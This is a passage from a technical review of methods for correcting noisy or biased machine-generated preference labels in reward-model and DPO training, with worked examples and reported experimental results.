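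For summaries and dialogue, the researchers used Qwen2.5-1.5B and the original human labels from public datasets, again with 40% flipped. In a second dialogue test, they replaced the random flips with labels from a weak judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and used labels from the much larger Qwen3-30B in place of human ones. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs. The table gives the win rates for these three tests when the policies generated text at a low temperature, which makes them pick the most probable words more often.

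| Task | Source of clean labels | Uncorrected | Corrected | All labels clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, random flips | people | 65.00% | 78.82% | 80.37% |
| Dialogue, random flips | people | 55.30% | 67.05% | 68.02% |
| Dialogue, weak judge | Qwen3-30B | 72.26% | 79.08% | 83.70% |

With random flips, debiased DPO came within two points of clean labels on both tasks. With the weak judge, it closed about 60% of the gap. The weak-judge result is more relevant because a real judge's errors follow patterns that random flips lack. Xia and colleagues didn't include rDPO in the comparison, although it was designed for random flips at a known rate and needs no human labels once ε is known.

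The experiments included no policy trained on the re-annotated 20% alone, so they don't show how much the machine labels contributed. They also didn't test the part of the method that handles older datasets, because the re-annotated pairs were a random sample of all the pairs and the true response ratio was therefore 1.

### Does the machine-labelled data add anything?

An experiment with image generators does include a policy trained only on the human labels. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, used residual correction to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL on 5,000 pairs of images. They kept the human labels on 1,250 pairs and had Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, label the rest. Its labels matched human ones about 80% of the time. The results are PickScores, which come from a model that predicts how much people will like an image:

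| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human + 3,750 machine, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human + 3,750 machine, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

The corrected policies matched those trained on four times as many human labels. On a second dataset, the gain over human labels alone was smaller, 0.05 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.07 for SDXL.

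Pham and colleagues also tried labels from CLIP, an older model that agreed with people only about half the time. Such labels are nearly worthless, so a corrected policy should do about as well as one trained on the human labels alone. This held on the second dataset, where the scores differed by 0.01 and 0.04. On the first dataset, however, Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached 21.90 with CLIP's labels, slightly above its score with 5,000 human labels. Information from CLIP can't explain that gain. It may be due to chance, or the correction may have trained the model harder, as rDPO may have done in the safety test. When people label a quarter of the pairs, the method multiplies each correction by four, so if the judge gives a response 0 and the person gives it 1, the training target becomes 4.

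More machine labels made little difference to the corrected score. With about 1,200 human-labelled pairs, it was 21.91 with 3,000 machine-labelled pairs, peaked at 21.96 with 38,000, and was 21.89 with 98,000. Uncorrected DPO peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 and fell to 21.69 with 98,000. This fits Xia's bound, in which the number of human labels soon becomes the limiting factor.

Pham and colleagues add that the judge must not have been trained on the double-labelled pairs. A judge that has memorised those human labels will agree with them almost perfectly, so the measured error will be close to zero even if the judge is often wrong on other pairs. A pretrained judge that has never seen the labels avoids this problem.

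### Two chances to be right

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that people prefer a policy's response to one from the reference model. There are two simpler ways to estimate this. The direct method uses a preference model, such as a judge, to compare new responses from the policy with the reference model's, and is only as accurate as the preference model. Importance sampling re-weights existing human labels by how much more likely each response is under the policy than under the reference model, so it depends on knowing the reference model's probabilities. The paper's doubly robust estimate is correct if either the preference model or the reference model's probabilities are correct.

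The doubly robust estimate starts with the direct method and adds a weighted average of the preference model's errors on the human-labelled pairs. If the preference model is right, its errors average to zero, so bad weights don't bias the estimate. If the weights are right, the added term cancels the direct method's error on average.

For example, suppose every response is good or bad. The reference model writes good responses 50% of the time and the policy 90% of the time. 80% of people prefer a good response to a bad one, and people choose evenly between two responses of the same kind. People then prefer the policy's response to the reference model's 62% of the time. Now suppose a judge wrongly puts the preference for good responses at 95%, and a developer wrongly believes the reference model writes good responses 60% of the time.

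| What is wrong | Direct method | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| The judge | 68% | 62% | 62% |
| The reference probabilities | 62% | 53% | 62% |
| Both | 68% | 53% | 63% |

Even when both are wrong, the estimate is only about a point too high, because its error depends on the product of the two mistakes. Debiased DPO has a similar safeguard, since its residuals average zero for any response ratio if the judge's preference probabilities are correct.

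Xu and colleagues train a policy to maximise this estimate, minus the usual Kullback-Leibler penalty. Identity preference optimization (IPO) has the same objective and doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model. Avoiding that assumption is useful when people's preferences are inconsistent, such as when they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, since no set of rewards can represent such a cycle.

Xia and colleagues extend the approach to a large machine-labelled dataset and a smaller human-labelled one, and call the resulting method debiased IPO. In large samples, no regular estimator of the preference probability has a lower variance than theirs, provided that the judge and the estimated response probabilities both become accurate enough as the data grow and that machine labels greatly outnumber human ones. The method takes more computation than debiased DPO because the policy must generate new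 responses throughout training and the judge must compare them.

In practice, the correction worked less well in IPO than in DPO. On the film reviews with 40% random flips, uncorrected IPO won 79.86% of comparisons, debiased IPO 87.44%, and IPO with clean labels 96.44%. The IPO policies had one pass over the data and the DPO policies had three, which may explain part of the difference. In a summarization test, Qwen3-30B was the judge and gpt-oss-20b was used in place of people, and the two models agreed on 78% of pairs. At low temperature, the correction raised the win rate from 77.63% to 79.00%, while clean labels gave 84.27%. At a higher temperature, it raised the win rate from 65.54% to 67.83%, but a simpler version of IPO, which trains on a fixed dataset without the correction, reached 74.55%.

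## Can weights be learned without a noise model?

Developers can learn useful weights without specifying a flip rate if they have some trusted human preferences to tune the weights on. Without trusted labels, a method has to compare each label with a model's own predictions. This comparison can reveal random flips, but it easily misses errors the model has already learned from the labels.

### Tuning weights on human preferences

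Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, give every training pair its own weight. They adjust the weights so that the trained reward model does well on a small target set of human preferences. The method, data weighting, works as follows:

1. Set every weight to 1 and train the reward model for part of a run, often a tenth.
2. Measure its loss on the target set.
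3. Calculate how that loss would change if each training pair counted slightly more. This derivative, the metagradient, takes account of every training step in that part of the run.
4. Lower the weights of pairs that raised the target loss, raise the weights of pairs that reduced it, and replace negative weights with zero.
5. Continue training with the new weights. After a complete run, restart the reward model but keep the weights.

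Some earlier methods looked only one training step ahead, which takes less computation, but Driss and colleagues found that very short parts made the results significantly worse.

One of their experiments uses real machine errors. Gemini 3 Flash relabelled 155,577 comparisons from Arena, a website whose users choose between two models' answers, and matched 68% of the users' choices. The researchers then trained reward models with half a billion parameters on 45,000 human-labelled pairs, 110,000 machine-labelled pairs, or both. The target set contained 3,000 human comparisons on expert-level prompts, and the test set contained another 547.

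Without weights, training on human labels alone gave the lowest test loss, machine labels alone gave the highest, and the mixture fell in between. Weighting brought the loss for machine labels much closer to the loss for human labels, and the mixture then had the lowest loss of all.

However, the weighted reward models used 3,000 human labels that the unweighted ones didn't. A fairer comparison would train the unweighted models on those labels too. The researchers did this for science, mathematics and coding prompts, with human-labelled training data. Tuning the weights on 250 target pairs and training on the rest gave a lower test loss than training on all the pairs. They did not report the same comparison for machine labels.

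Tuning 155,000 weights on 3,000 comparisons can also overfit the target set, and the researchers saw signs of this in the mixed-data experiment. A more compact version calculates each weight from numerical representations of the prompt and the two responses. It has only 4,609 parameters and can weight new pairs. In tests on science prompts, it did about as well as individual weights.

Dropping pairs is a cruder alternative to weighting them. With 155,000 human-labelled pairs and the science target, data weighting reached a test loss of 0.578, while the best of three methods that keep only the highest-scoring pairs reached 0.619. Aggressive selection can also create a length bias. In the top 10% of pairs kept by one selection method, TracIn, people had preferred the shorter response 81% of the time, compared with 40% in the full dataset. The resulting reward model had a test loss of 1.739,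 far worse than the 0.693 it would get by scoring all responses equally.

### Are learned weights the same as correction weights?

In theory, tuning can recover the correction weights without a flip rate. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, consider an ideal case with unlimited data and a separate weight for each possible label on each pair. Let g₊ be the weight on a label for response A and g₋ the weight on a label for response B. If the machine chooses A with probability p̃, weighted training leads to a reward gap of

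ln(p̃/(1 − p̃)) + ln(g₊/g₋).

The correct gap is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of people who prefer A. The best weights therefore satisfy

g₊/g₋ = [p/(1 − p)] / [p̃/(1 − p̃)].

This is also the ratio of the two correction weights. In the running example, where 80% of people prefer A and the machine chooses A 68% of the time, the ratio is 1.88. The correction weights of 1.18 and 0.63 have this ratio, but so do weights of 0.94 and 0.50, which lead to the same reward gap. Ideal tuning therefore determines w for each pair only up to a common factor.

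Data weighting doesn't meet these conditions. Each training pair has only one label and one weight, and that weight also depends on how closely the pair resembles the target set. The target doesn't have to be a preference loss. In another experiment, Driss and colleagues tuned the weights so that the reward model would rank chatbots in the same order as human votes. The median rank correlation on chatbots left out of the tuning rose from 0.83 to 0.95. Such weights can be useful, but they don't estimate the probability that a human would give a label divided by the probability that the machine would.

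### Replacing the clean set with a consistency check

Qu and colleagues apply tuned weights to DPO. A small network calculates each label's weight from the difference and the sum of the policy's implicit rewards for the two responses. One version tunes this network on clean labels. It takes a trial training step with the current weights, measures the policy's loss on the clean set, and adjusts the network to reduce that loss.

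The metadata-free version replaces the clean set with the policy's own preferences. It translates each prompt into Chinese and back into English but leaves the responses unchanged. If the policy gives one response at least a 60% chance of being better under the original prompt, that preference becomes the label for the translated prompt. The method then adjusts the weights so that training makes the policy more confident in these labels.

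This check can detect judgements that depend on the exact wording of a prompt, but not a stable bias. A policy that favours long responses will usually choose the same response under both prompts, because the responses haven't changed. The resulting weights are a heuristic inspired by the theory of w.

The experiments used only random flips. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on summaries from TL;DR and dialogues from HH-RLHF, with 20% to 40% of the labels flipped. GPT-5.1 compared each policy's responses with those of a plain DPO policy on 800 prompts. The table gives the share of comparisons each method won, with ties not counted as wins. The "fixed rule" weights each label by the probability that the policy gives it.

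| Task and flip rate | Fixed rule | Tuned on clean labels | Metadata-free | Average weight: unflipped, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 20% | 55.0% | 52.8% | 61.6% | 0.72, 0.33 |
| Summaries, 30% | 61.5% | 61.9% | 61.1% | 0.69, 0.39 |
| Summaries, 40% | 49.4% | 62.6% | 61.1% | 0.56, 0.41 |
| Dialogue, 20% | 62.6% | 58.9% | 65.1% | 0.54, 0.39 |
| Dialogue, 30% | 63.9% | 73.4% | 74.0% | 0.54, 0.40 |
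| Dialogue, 40% | 37.5% | 39.0% | 40.6% | 0.52, 0.50 |

The last two columns show results for the metadata-free version, which did about as well as the version with clean labels in four settings and better in the other two. Qu and colleagues suggest that the small clean set may not have represented human preferences well. At the highest flip rate on dialogue, the learned weights barely distinguished flipped labels from the rest. The unbiased loss, rDPO, won between 41% and 54% of comparisons across the six settings.

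The fixed rule can't correct for label noise, although it did well in some settings. If the policy favours A by a gap g, each A label widens the gap with a force of σ(−g), which the rule multiplies by σ(g). Each B label narrows the gap with a force of σ(g), which the rule multiplies by σ(−g). The two products are equal, so the more common label determines which way the gap moves, whatever its size. If the machine chooses A 68% of the time, the gap passes the correct value of 1.39 and keeps growing until training stops.

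### Weakening only the labels that the model contradicts

Using a model to find errors in its own training labels is an older idea. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), Wang and colleagues trained several reward models on the same data and defined each pair's "preference strength" as the average reward gap in favour of the response labelled as better. A negative strength suggested that the label was wrong, so they tried flipping the labels on the pairs with the lowest strength.

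Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, replace the choice between keeping and flipping a label with a gradual adjustment. Their method, RW-DPO, gives each label a reliability v between 0 and 1. (The paper calls it w, but it isn't the correction weight.) The loss is the flipping-aware loss from *When Human Preferences Flip* with a flip rate of 1 − v, so a label with v below 0.5 counts in favour of the other response. In RW-DPO, however, each label has its own v, and no regression predicts it from the responses. Because one free number per label could explain away all the data, the method adds a penalty for lowering v. Training proceeds as follows:

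1. Train the policy with ordinary DPO, with every v equal to 1.
2. Calculate each pair's reward gap in favour of the labelled response, and divide it by a measure of how widely the gaps vary across the dataset.
3. Keep v at 1 if the policy agrees with the label or contradicts it by less than a chosen cutoff. Lower v for stronger contradictions.
4. Continue training the policy with the new reliabilities, then update them again.

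In the language-model experiments, the cutoff was 0.85 units of spread. A label that the policy contradicted by two units would get a reliability of 0.66 at the first update. With these settings, v never falls below 0.5, so the method weakened suspicious labels but didn't reverse them.

You can't reliably tell from a single label whether it was flipped, even if you know the true rewards. Suppose the true gap is 1.39 and flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely. The best possible guess is wrong 20% of the time, because one person in five chooses the less popular response even without any flipping. Luo and colleagues prove that finding every flip among n pairs requires reward gaps of around ln n, or about 10 for 20,000 pairs. RW-DPO therefore treats a strong contradiction as a sign of error, a heuristic for ordinary preference data, rather than estimating w.

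The researchers ran simulations with a known true reward, so they could measure each estimate's error. With randomly flipped labels, the average relative error was 0.63 for DPO and 0.38 for RW-DPO. When the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, the errors were 0.67 and 0.53. Training on clean labels gave errors of 0.16 and 0.17.

Most of this improvement came from correcting the size of the reward gaps. Rankings depend on the relative importance of the features, and Luo and colleagues measured the error in this as the angle between the estimated and true rewards. In the feature-dependent test, RW-DPO reduced the angle only from 0.591 to 0.566 radians, while clean labels gave 0.153. They explain that feature-dependent flips can pull the initial DPO fit towards the wrong reward, and RW-DPO may then stay near it. The risk would be greater with labels like those of the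 Llama teachers, which reversed more than half of the human preferences.

For the language-model test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons and flipped up to 30% of the labels at random. A Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model compared each policy's responses with those of a DPO policy trained on the unflipped labels. PLC-DPO, another recent method, mixes the loss on each label with the loss on its reverse. These are the win rates, averaged over three runs:

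| Labels flipped | DPO | Unbiased loss (rDPO) | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | not tested | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO held its win rate as noise increased, even though it lowered the reliability of only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the unflipped ones. PLC-DPO spread its corrections across flipped and unflipped labels as if at random, yet its win rate was just as high. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been flipped. Much of their advantage may therefore come from limiting how strongly the policy fits individual labels.

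### Skywork-Reward-V2 and its 40 million pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* relabels and drops pairs instead of giving them fractional weights. It collects 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and trains eight reward models on 26 million of them. People verified only a small part of the data.

The first stage produced about one million pairs over eight rounds. Before labelling, a language model described each pair's task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good response should contain. Each round then had four parts:

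1. Human annotators checked some pairs to produce "gold" labels. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run code to test it, but the final decision was theirs.
2. Several language models labelled other pairs to produce "silver" labels. Their prompts included similar pairs with gold labels. The developers randomised the order of the responses and combined repeated votes from each model.
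3. The developers trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones.
4. They searched the unverified data for pairs similar to those that the reward model had misranked or was unsure about, and sent these to the language models in the next round. A misranked pair could bring in up to eight similar ones. A correctly ranked pair brought in fewer as the reward model's confidence increased.

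The second stage applied two consistency filters to tens of millions of other pairs, without further human labelling. The first filter kept an existing label if the best reward model from the first stage gave it a probability above 0.5. Otherwise, language models relabelled the pair using similar gold examples. The second filter used another reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs. To pass, an existing label had to match this model's prediction and that of either the language models or the best reward model. About 5 million pairs passed without new labels.

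In an experiment with an early, 16-million-pair version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not raise the reward model's average score above that of the initial model, while adding curated pairs kept raising it. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on only 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the mixture, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Adding the discarded pairs to the training data with their labels reversed raised the final 8-billion-parameter model's average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. Its score on the benchmark of real human preferences rose from 77.3 to 79.8. This suggests that many of the original labels were wrong, not just uncertain.

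A smaller experiment on the first round compared ways of curating the data. Filtering with language models alone improved the average benchmark score by 0.1 points over the initial model, and showing those language models similar gold examples added another 0.9 points. Human curation improved the score by 2.3 points over the initial model.

Careful checking improved the score more than human choice alone. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. Adding descriptions of the task and of what to look for raised it to 72.1, and the full procedure, with search engines and other tools, to 74.2. Several of the benchmarks test factual or mathematical correctness, so these gains don't show how much closer the labels came to ordinary human preferences.

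Changing the training loss was a poor substitute for better data. Among reward models based on Gemma 2 27B, no variant with a modified loss scored higher on average than Skywork's earlier model, although the developers caution that this may not hold for other models. Research published in 2026 on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer, also found that modified algorithms did not compensate for noisy data.

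### Correct labels that look wrong

Using a reward model to check its own training labels may remove correct but uncommon preferences. Suppose annotators correctly label 100 similar pairs, preferring model A's response in 80 and model B's in 20. A reward model that has learned the majority preference contradicts the 20 labels for B. Dropping those labels leaves 80 for A, and flipping them gives 100 for A. Either way, no labels for B remain, which is the same lack of support that prevents re-weighting from working, and the reward gap can grow without limit.

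Uncommon requests are also at risk. If people usually prefer detailed answers but want a one-word answer to one rare type of question, a reward model may still score detailed answers higher for that type, contradicting the correct labels.

The methods offer partial protection. RW-DPO leaves mild disagreements alone, and Skywork's first filter sends contradicted labels for another judgement instead of deleting them. Data weighting goes further, because a label can keep a high weight if it improves predictions on the human target set, even if it disagrees with the reward model's prediction. But the target set must contain similar preferences, and a preference found in one comparison in a thousand would appear only about three times among 3,000 target pairs.

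### Can a large network ignore its weights?

Importance weights can lose their effect when a network fits all its training data. In *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019), Byrd and Lipton found that weights influenced neural networks early in training, but that the influence faded as training continued. Some forms of regularisation restored part of it.

The logistic loss explains why. Suppose a network can fit one wrong label separately from all the others, starting from a reward gap of zero. At each moment, the label pushes the gap g in the wrong direction with a force of wσ(−g). A small weight slows this down but doesn't stop it:

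| Training time (arbitrary units) | Wrong gap with weight 1 | Wrong gap with weight 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 3.9 |

After long training, the network is 98% confident in the wrong preference even though the label has only a twentieth of its normal weight. This can happen with exact correction weights too, because the theory behind them applies to averages over many labels, not to a network that memorises each one. Only a weight of zero removes the label's influence completely.

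Driss and colleagues tuned weights on a reward model with half a billion parameters, then used them unchanged to train models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters for a single pass over the data, as is common for reward models. The weights lowered the test loss at every size. Learned weights can therefore still affect a large language model, but the experiment doesn't show whether that effect would last over repeated passes over the same labels.

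## When is a correction needed?

Whether a reward model trained on imperfect machine labels needs a correction depends mainly on the pattern of the errors and on how the developer will use the rewards.

### When only the order matters

A developer who samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward needs only their ranking. If the noise is symmetric and labels are plentiful, the reward model still learns to rank responses correctly, though it underestimates the differences between them. A correction would then help little, and one that assumes too high a flip rate could do harm.

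Machine labels are cheap, so at moderate flip rates it is usually easier to offset the noise by collecting more labels than to estimate the flip rate. The main exception is a dataset whose comparisons are spread very unevenly across pairs, because noise can then reverse the order of two responses that were never compared directly. Choosing the pairs at random makes this less likely.

Whether imperfect labels are good enough can also depend on the training loss. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) labelled HH-RLHF pairs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. In a small test with four annotators, an IPO policy trained on the probe's labels beat one trained on 50,000 original labels. With DPO, the probe's labels did worse than the original ones but clearly better than random labels.

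### When the size of the rewards matters

In reinforcement learning with a Kullback-Leibler penalty of weight τ, the ideal policy depends on the reward divided by τ, so noise that halves every reward gap has the same effect as doubling τ. Suppose two responses have a correct reward gap of 1.39 and equal probability under the starting model. With τ = 0.5, the ideal policy chooses the better one 94% of the time. If noise halves the gap, this falls to 80%.

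No single τ restores both large and small gaps, because flips shrink large gaps proportionally more. Halving τ would work if the shrinkage were uniform. A developer who picks τ by testing policies on human judgements will still undo part of the shrinkage without having to measure it.

Some training methods are unaffected by the overall scale of the rewards. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 4, 2 and 0 become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and so do the shrunken rewards of 1.58, 0.79 and 0 from the earlier example. Only uneven shrinkage can therefore affect the policy.

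Shrinkage is more serious when developers add rewards from different models. Suppose response A is safer than B by 2 points, and B is more helpful by 1.5, so A's total reward is 0.5 higher. If the safety model is trained on labels with 20% random flips and the helpfulness model on clean labels, the safety gap shrinks to 0.99 and B's total becomes 0.51 higher. Symmetric noise reverses the decision even though each model ranks the two responses correctly on its own criterion.

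### When the errors favour a feature

Systematic bias requires human labels on the pairs it affects, because neither correcting with a single flip rate nor adding more machine labels can remove it.

Adding a few human labels to the machine labels doesn't help much either, as Xia and colleagues warn. The length-biased judge from earlier chose the long response on 62.2% of similar pairs, while people chose it on 37.8%. If 10,000 machine labels are pooled with 200 human ones, the long response is still preferred 61.8% of the time. The reward gap in its favour falls only from 0.50 to 0.48, when it should be −0.50. The human labels need to be used to estimate the machine's error, as in residual correction, or given much more weight.

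Which pairs people label also matters. Mikhailov and colleagues found a length bias that was absent between responses of similar length, so human labels on such pairs alone would not have revealed it.

Disagreement between machine judges can also help identify which labels need correction. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a paper on grammar correction, four annotators checked 50 pairs on which three language models agreed and 50 on which they split two to one. Where the annotators reached a consensus, the machine label matched it on 77.4% of the unanimous pairs and 57.9% of the split ones. Human labels would correct more mistakes per pair on the split ones. But the unanimous judges were still wrong on more than a fifth of the pairs where annotators reached a consensus, so a developer who checks only split votes will miss the errors that judges share.

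When human labels are concentrated on one kind of pair, their unweighted average no longer represents the whole dataset. Suppose pairs with very different lengths make up a fifth of the data but half of the human-labelled sample. In residual correction, each of those pairs needs a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and each other pair needs a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Without these weights, the correction would overstate the dataset's length bias.

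### How strong should the correction be?

Residual correction is right on average, but with few human labels it can be so noisy that leaving the bias alone would be better. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, choose a correction between these extremes. They apply it to the gradient, which gives the direction and size of each training update. Each step uses three averages:

- h, the gradient from human labels on n double-labelled pairs
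- m, the gradient from machine labels on the same n pairs
- M, the gradient from machine labels on N other pairs

The estimator combines them as

ĝ = m + a(h − m) + b(M − m).

With a = 1 and b = 1, this is M + (h − m), the residual correction. With a = 0 and b = 1, it uses only M, which leaves the machine's bias uncorrected. With a = 1 and b = 0, it uses only the human labels.

The estimator's bias is (1 − a)B, where B is the size of the difference between the expected machine gradient and the expected human one. Only a = 1 removes this bias for every judge, but the variance is then at least S/n, where S is the part of the variance in a human-labelled gradient that the machine's gradient on the same pair can't predict. Adding machine labels doesn't lower this minimum, since they don't show how people would have judged the n pairs.

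If machine labels are unlimited and b has its best value, the expected squared error is

(1 − a)²B² + a²S/n.

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Their sum is smallest at

a* = B²/(B² + S/n).

Suppose B² is 0.04 and S is 4. The best weight then depends on the number of human labels:

| Human labels (n) | Best weight a* | Error with a = 0 | Error with a = 1 | Error with a = a* |
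|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.040 | 0.400 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.040 | 0.004 | 0.0036 |

With 10 human labels, the error is ten times as large with a full correction as with none. The two errors are equal when the number of human labels, n, is S/B², which is 100 here. With 1,000 labels, a full correction is nearly as good as the best mixture, so there is little reason to accept any bias.

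B and S are unknown in practice. For reward models and DPO, the method adjusts a and b after every training step. It splits the human-labelled batch into two halves and compares their gradients, so that the random error in one half doesn't look like bias in the other.

The n in the formula is the number of human-labelled pairs in one training batch, so the rule relies too much on the machine labels. In the reward model experiments, a batch contained 16 human-labelled pairs, while the whole set contained about 3,900 at the middle setting. With the example's B² and S, the best weight is 0.14 for the batch and 0.97 for the whole set. Much of the random error cancels out over many steps, but the bias does not, because it has the same direction at each step. Frankel and colleagues' convergence theorem therefore includes a remaining error that depends on (1 − a)²B². They also describe a variant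 that keeps a running estimate of the bias and subtracts the part that remains.

### What ABC-Align gained

In the reward model experiments, the researchers trained only the scalar head of Llama 3.2 3B on Skywork's 80,000 preference pairs. They kept the original labels on 1%, 5% or 10% of the pairs and randomly flipped 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels on the rest to imitate a judge. They compared ABC-Align with training on the original labels alone, with pooling all the labels, and with PP-SSL, which tunes b but keeps a = 1. With 1% original labels and 20% flips, ABC-Align ranked 77% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for training on the original labels alone.

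The table adds results from two outside benchmarks and from DPO, all with 10% of the machine labels flipped:

| Test | Original labels kept | Those labels alone | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, RewardBench | 5% | 61.1% | 64.8% | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| Reward model, PPE human preferences | 5% | 56.9% | 59.8% | 62.3% | 65.0% |
| DPO, held-out pairs | 5% | 64% | 67% | 69% | 72% |
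| DPO, held-out pairs | 30% | 68% | 70% | 72% | 75% |

The DPO policies, also based on Llama 3.2 3B, learned from UltraFeedback's machine-generated labels, so the DPO rows show how well each method recovered one machine's preferences after some of the labels were randomly flipped.

The GRPO experiment used school mathematics problems. A program checked the answers to some of them, and a less reliable reward model scored the rest. ABC-Align solved 72.1% of test problems when the program checked answers to 5% of the training problems, and 75.2% when it checked 30%. PP-SSL was only 1.5 to 2 points behind.

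Allowing some bias helped only slightly when both methods were tuned by hand. With 5% original labels and 10% flips, the best fixed setting reached about 69% for ABC-Align and about 67% with a = 1. With automatic tuning, ABC-Align reached 68% and PP-SSL reached 64%, so most of that gap came from PP-SSL's poor tuning. These accuracies are hard to reconcile with the 77% that ABC-Align reached with fewer and noisier labels.

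The best fixed setting was a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, at which m cancels out and the update is 20% human gradient and 80% machine gradient. A developer can get the same update by giving the human labels extra weight, without a residual correction. Plain pooling is nearly the same mixture, with 5% human gradient instead of 20%, so it is surprising that it trailed ABC-Align by 3 to 7 points in the main comparison.

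Random flips are also the case where rankings should need the least correction. A more relevant test instead used labels from other reward models, which disagreed with the original labels mostly over features such as length and formatting. The original labels alone, on 5% of pairs, gave 66% accuracy.

| Source of machine labels | Agreement with original labels | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
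| Llama 3.2 1B | 82% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 74% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 Large | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scalar head | 50% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

In the last row, ABC-Align gained five points from an untrained head, which agrees with the original labels no more often than chance. Something besides information from the judge therefore seems to have improved the scores. The head's labels may have kept the reward model from overfitting the few original ones. PP-SSL gained nothing from the same head, as theory predicts.

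### How many human labels can a judge save?

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit for a related problem, estimating how often a model's answers are right. A judge scores many answers, and trusted labels on a few of them correct its bias. If the judge's scores have correlation ρ with the true ones, the best unbiased method is at most as precise as using 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many trusted labels without the judge, however many answers the judge scores.

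If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the judge saves at most half of the trusted labels. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to three-quarters of them. In tests on the multiple-choice exam MMLU and on MT-Bench, judges giving yes-or-no scores could save less than half of the labels, except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

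A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee any saving. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a judge marks 90% of its answers as right, chosen at random. The judge agrees with the true labels 82% of the time, and its average score matches the model's accuracy, but its scores carry no information about which answers are right.

The formula with ρ also applies to training. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that prediction-powered methods for fitting models also work by reducing the variance of an average gradient. Frankel's floor S/n is the same result in different notation, since S is 1 − ρ² times the variance of the human-labelled gradient.

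The guarantee of at most half doesn't apply directly, because a preference dataset has no evaluated model whose accuracy could be compared with the judge's, but the numbers are similar. At the start of training, when the reward model scores all responses equally, ρ is roughly twice the agreement rate minus 1. Using a judge that agrees with people on 70% of pairs is then equivalent to having 1.2 times as many human labels. The factor is 1.6 for a judge that agrees on 80% of pairs and about 2 for one that agrees on 85%.

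These limits apply only to methods that stay unbiased for every possible judge. The perfect imitator from earlier agrees with people on 68% of pairs, and each of its labels is as good as a human label. Yet an unbiased correction gains only as much from these labels as it would from 15% more human ones. A developer who knew how good the machine labels were could train on them alone. ABC-Align can exceed the limit because it is not held to that requirement, but only if it estimates the bias well, and that estimate also depends on the human labels.

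With very few human labels, even a correction that tunes its own strength can do harm. Mani and colleagues show that for normally distributed data, such a correction beats the human labels alone only if ρ is above 1/√(n − 2). With 200 labels, this threshold is 0.07, which almost any usable judge exceeds. With 16 labels, it is 0.27, or 0.41 if the method uses separate halves of the sample for tuning and estimation. A judge with 70% agreement has a correlation of about 0.41.

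### When people are the less accurate labellers

All of these corrections treat the human labels as right. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) notes that differences between people and machines can also come from human biases, and that correcting towards people makes sense only if the goal is to match human judgments. Dorner and colleagues similarly point out that labels from poorly instructed crowdworkers may need correcting.

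Suppose a correct answer sounds cautious and a wrong one sounds confident. A judge that checks the facts chooses the correct answer 90% of the time, but hurried annotators choose it only 40% of the time. Residual correction changes the reward gap from 2.20 in favour of the correct answer to 0.41 in favour of the wrong one. ABC-Align would do much the same with enough human labels, because the large disagreement looks like a large machine bias and pushes a towards 1.

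If the annotators were careless instead of biased and chose the correct answer 75% of the time, the correction would shrink the gap to 1.10 without reversing it. This would do less harm, but the developer would still have paid for human labels that made the reward model worse.

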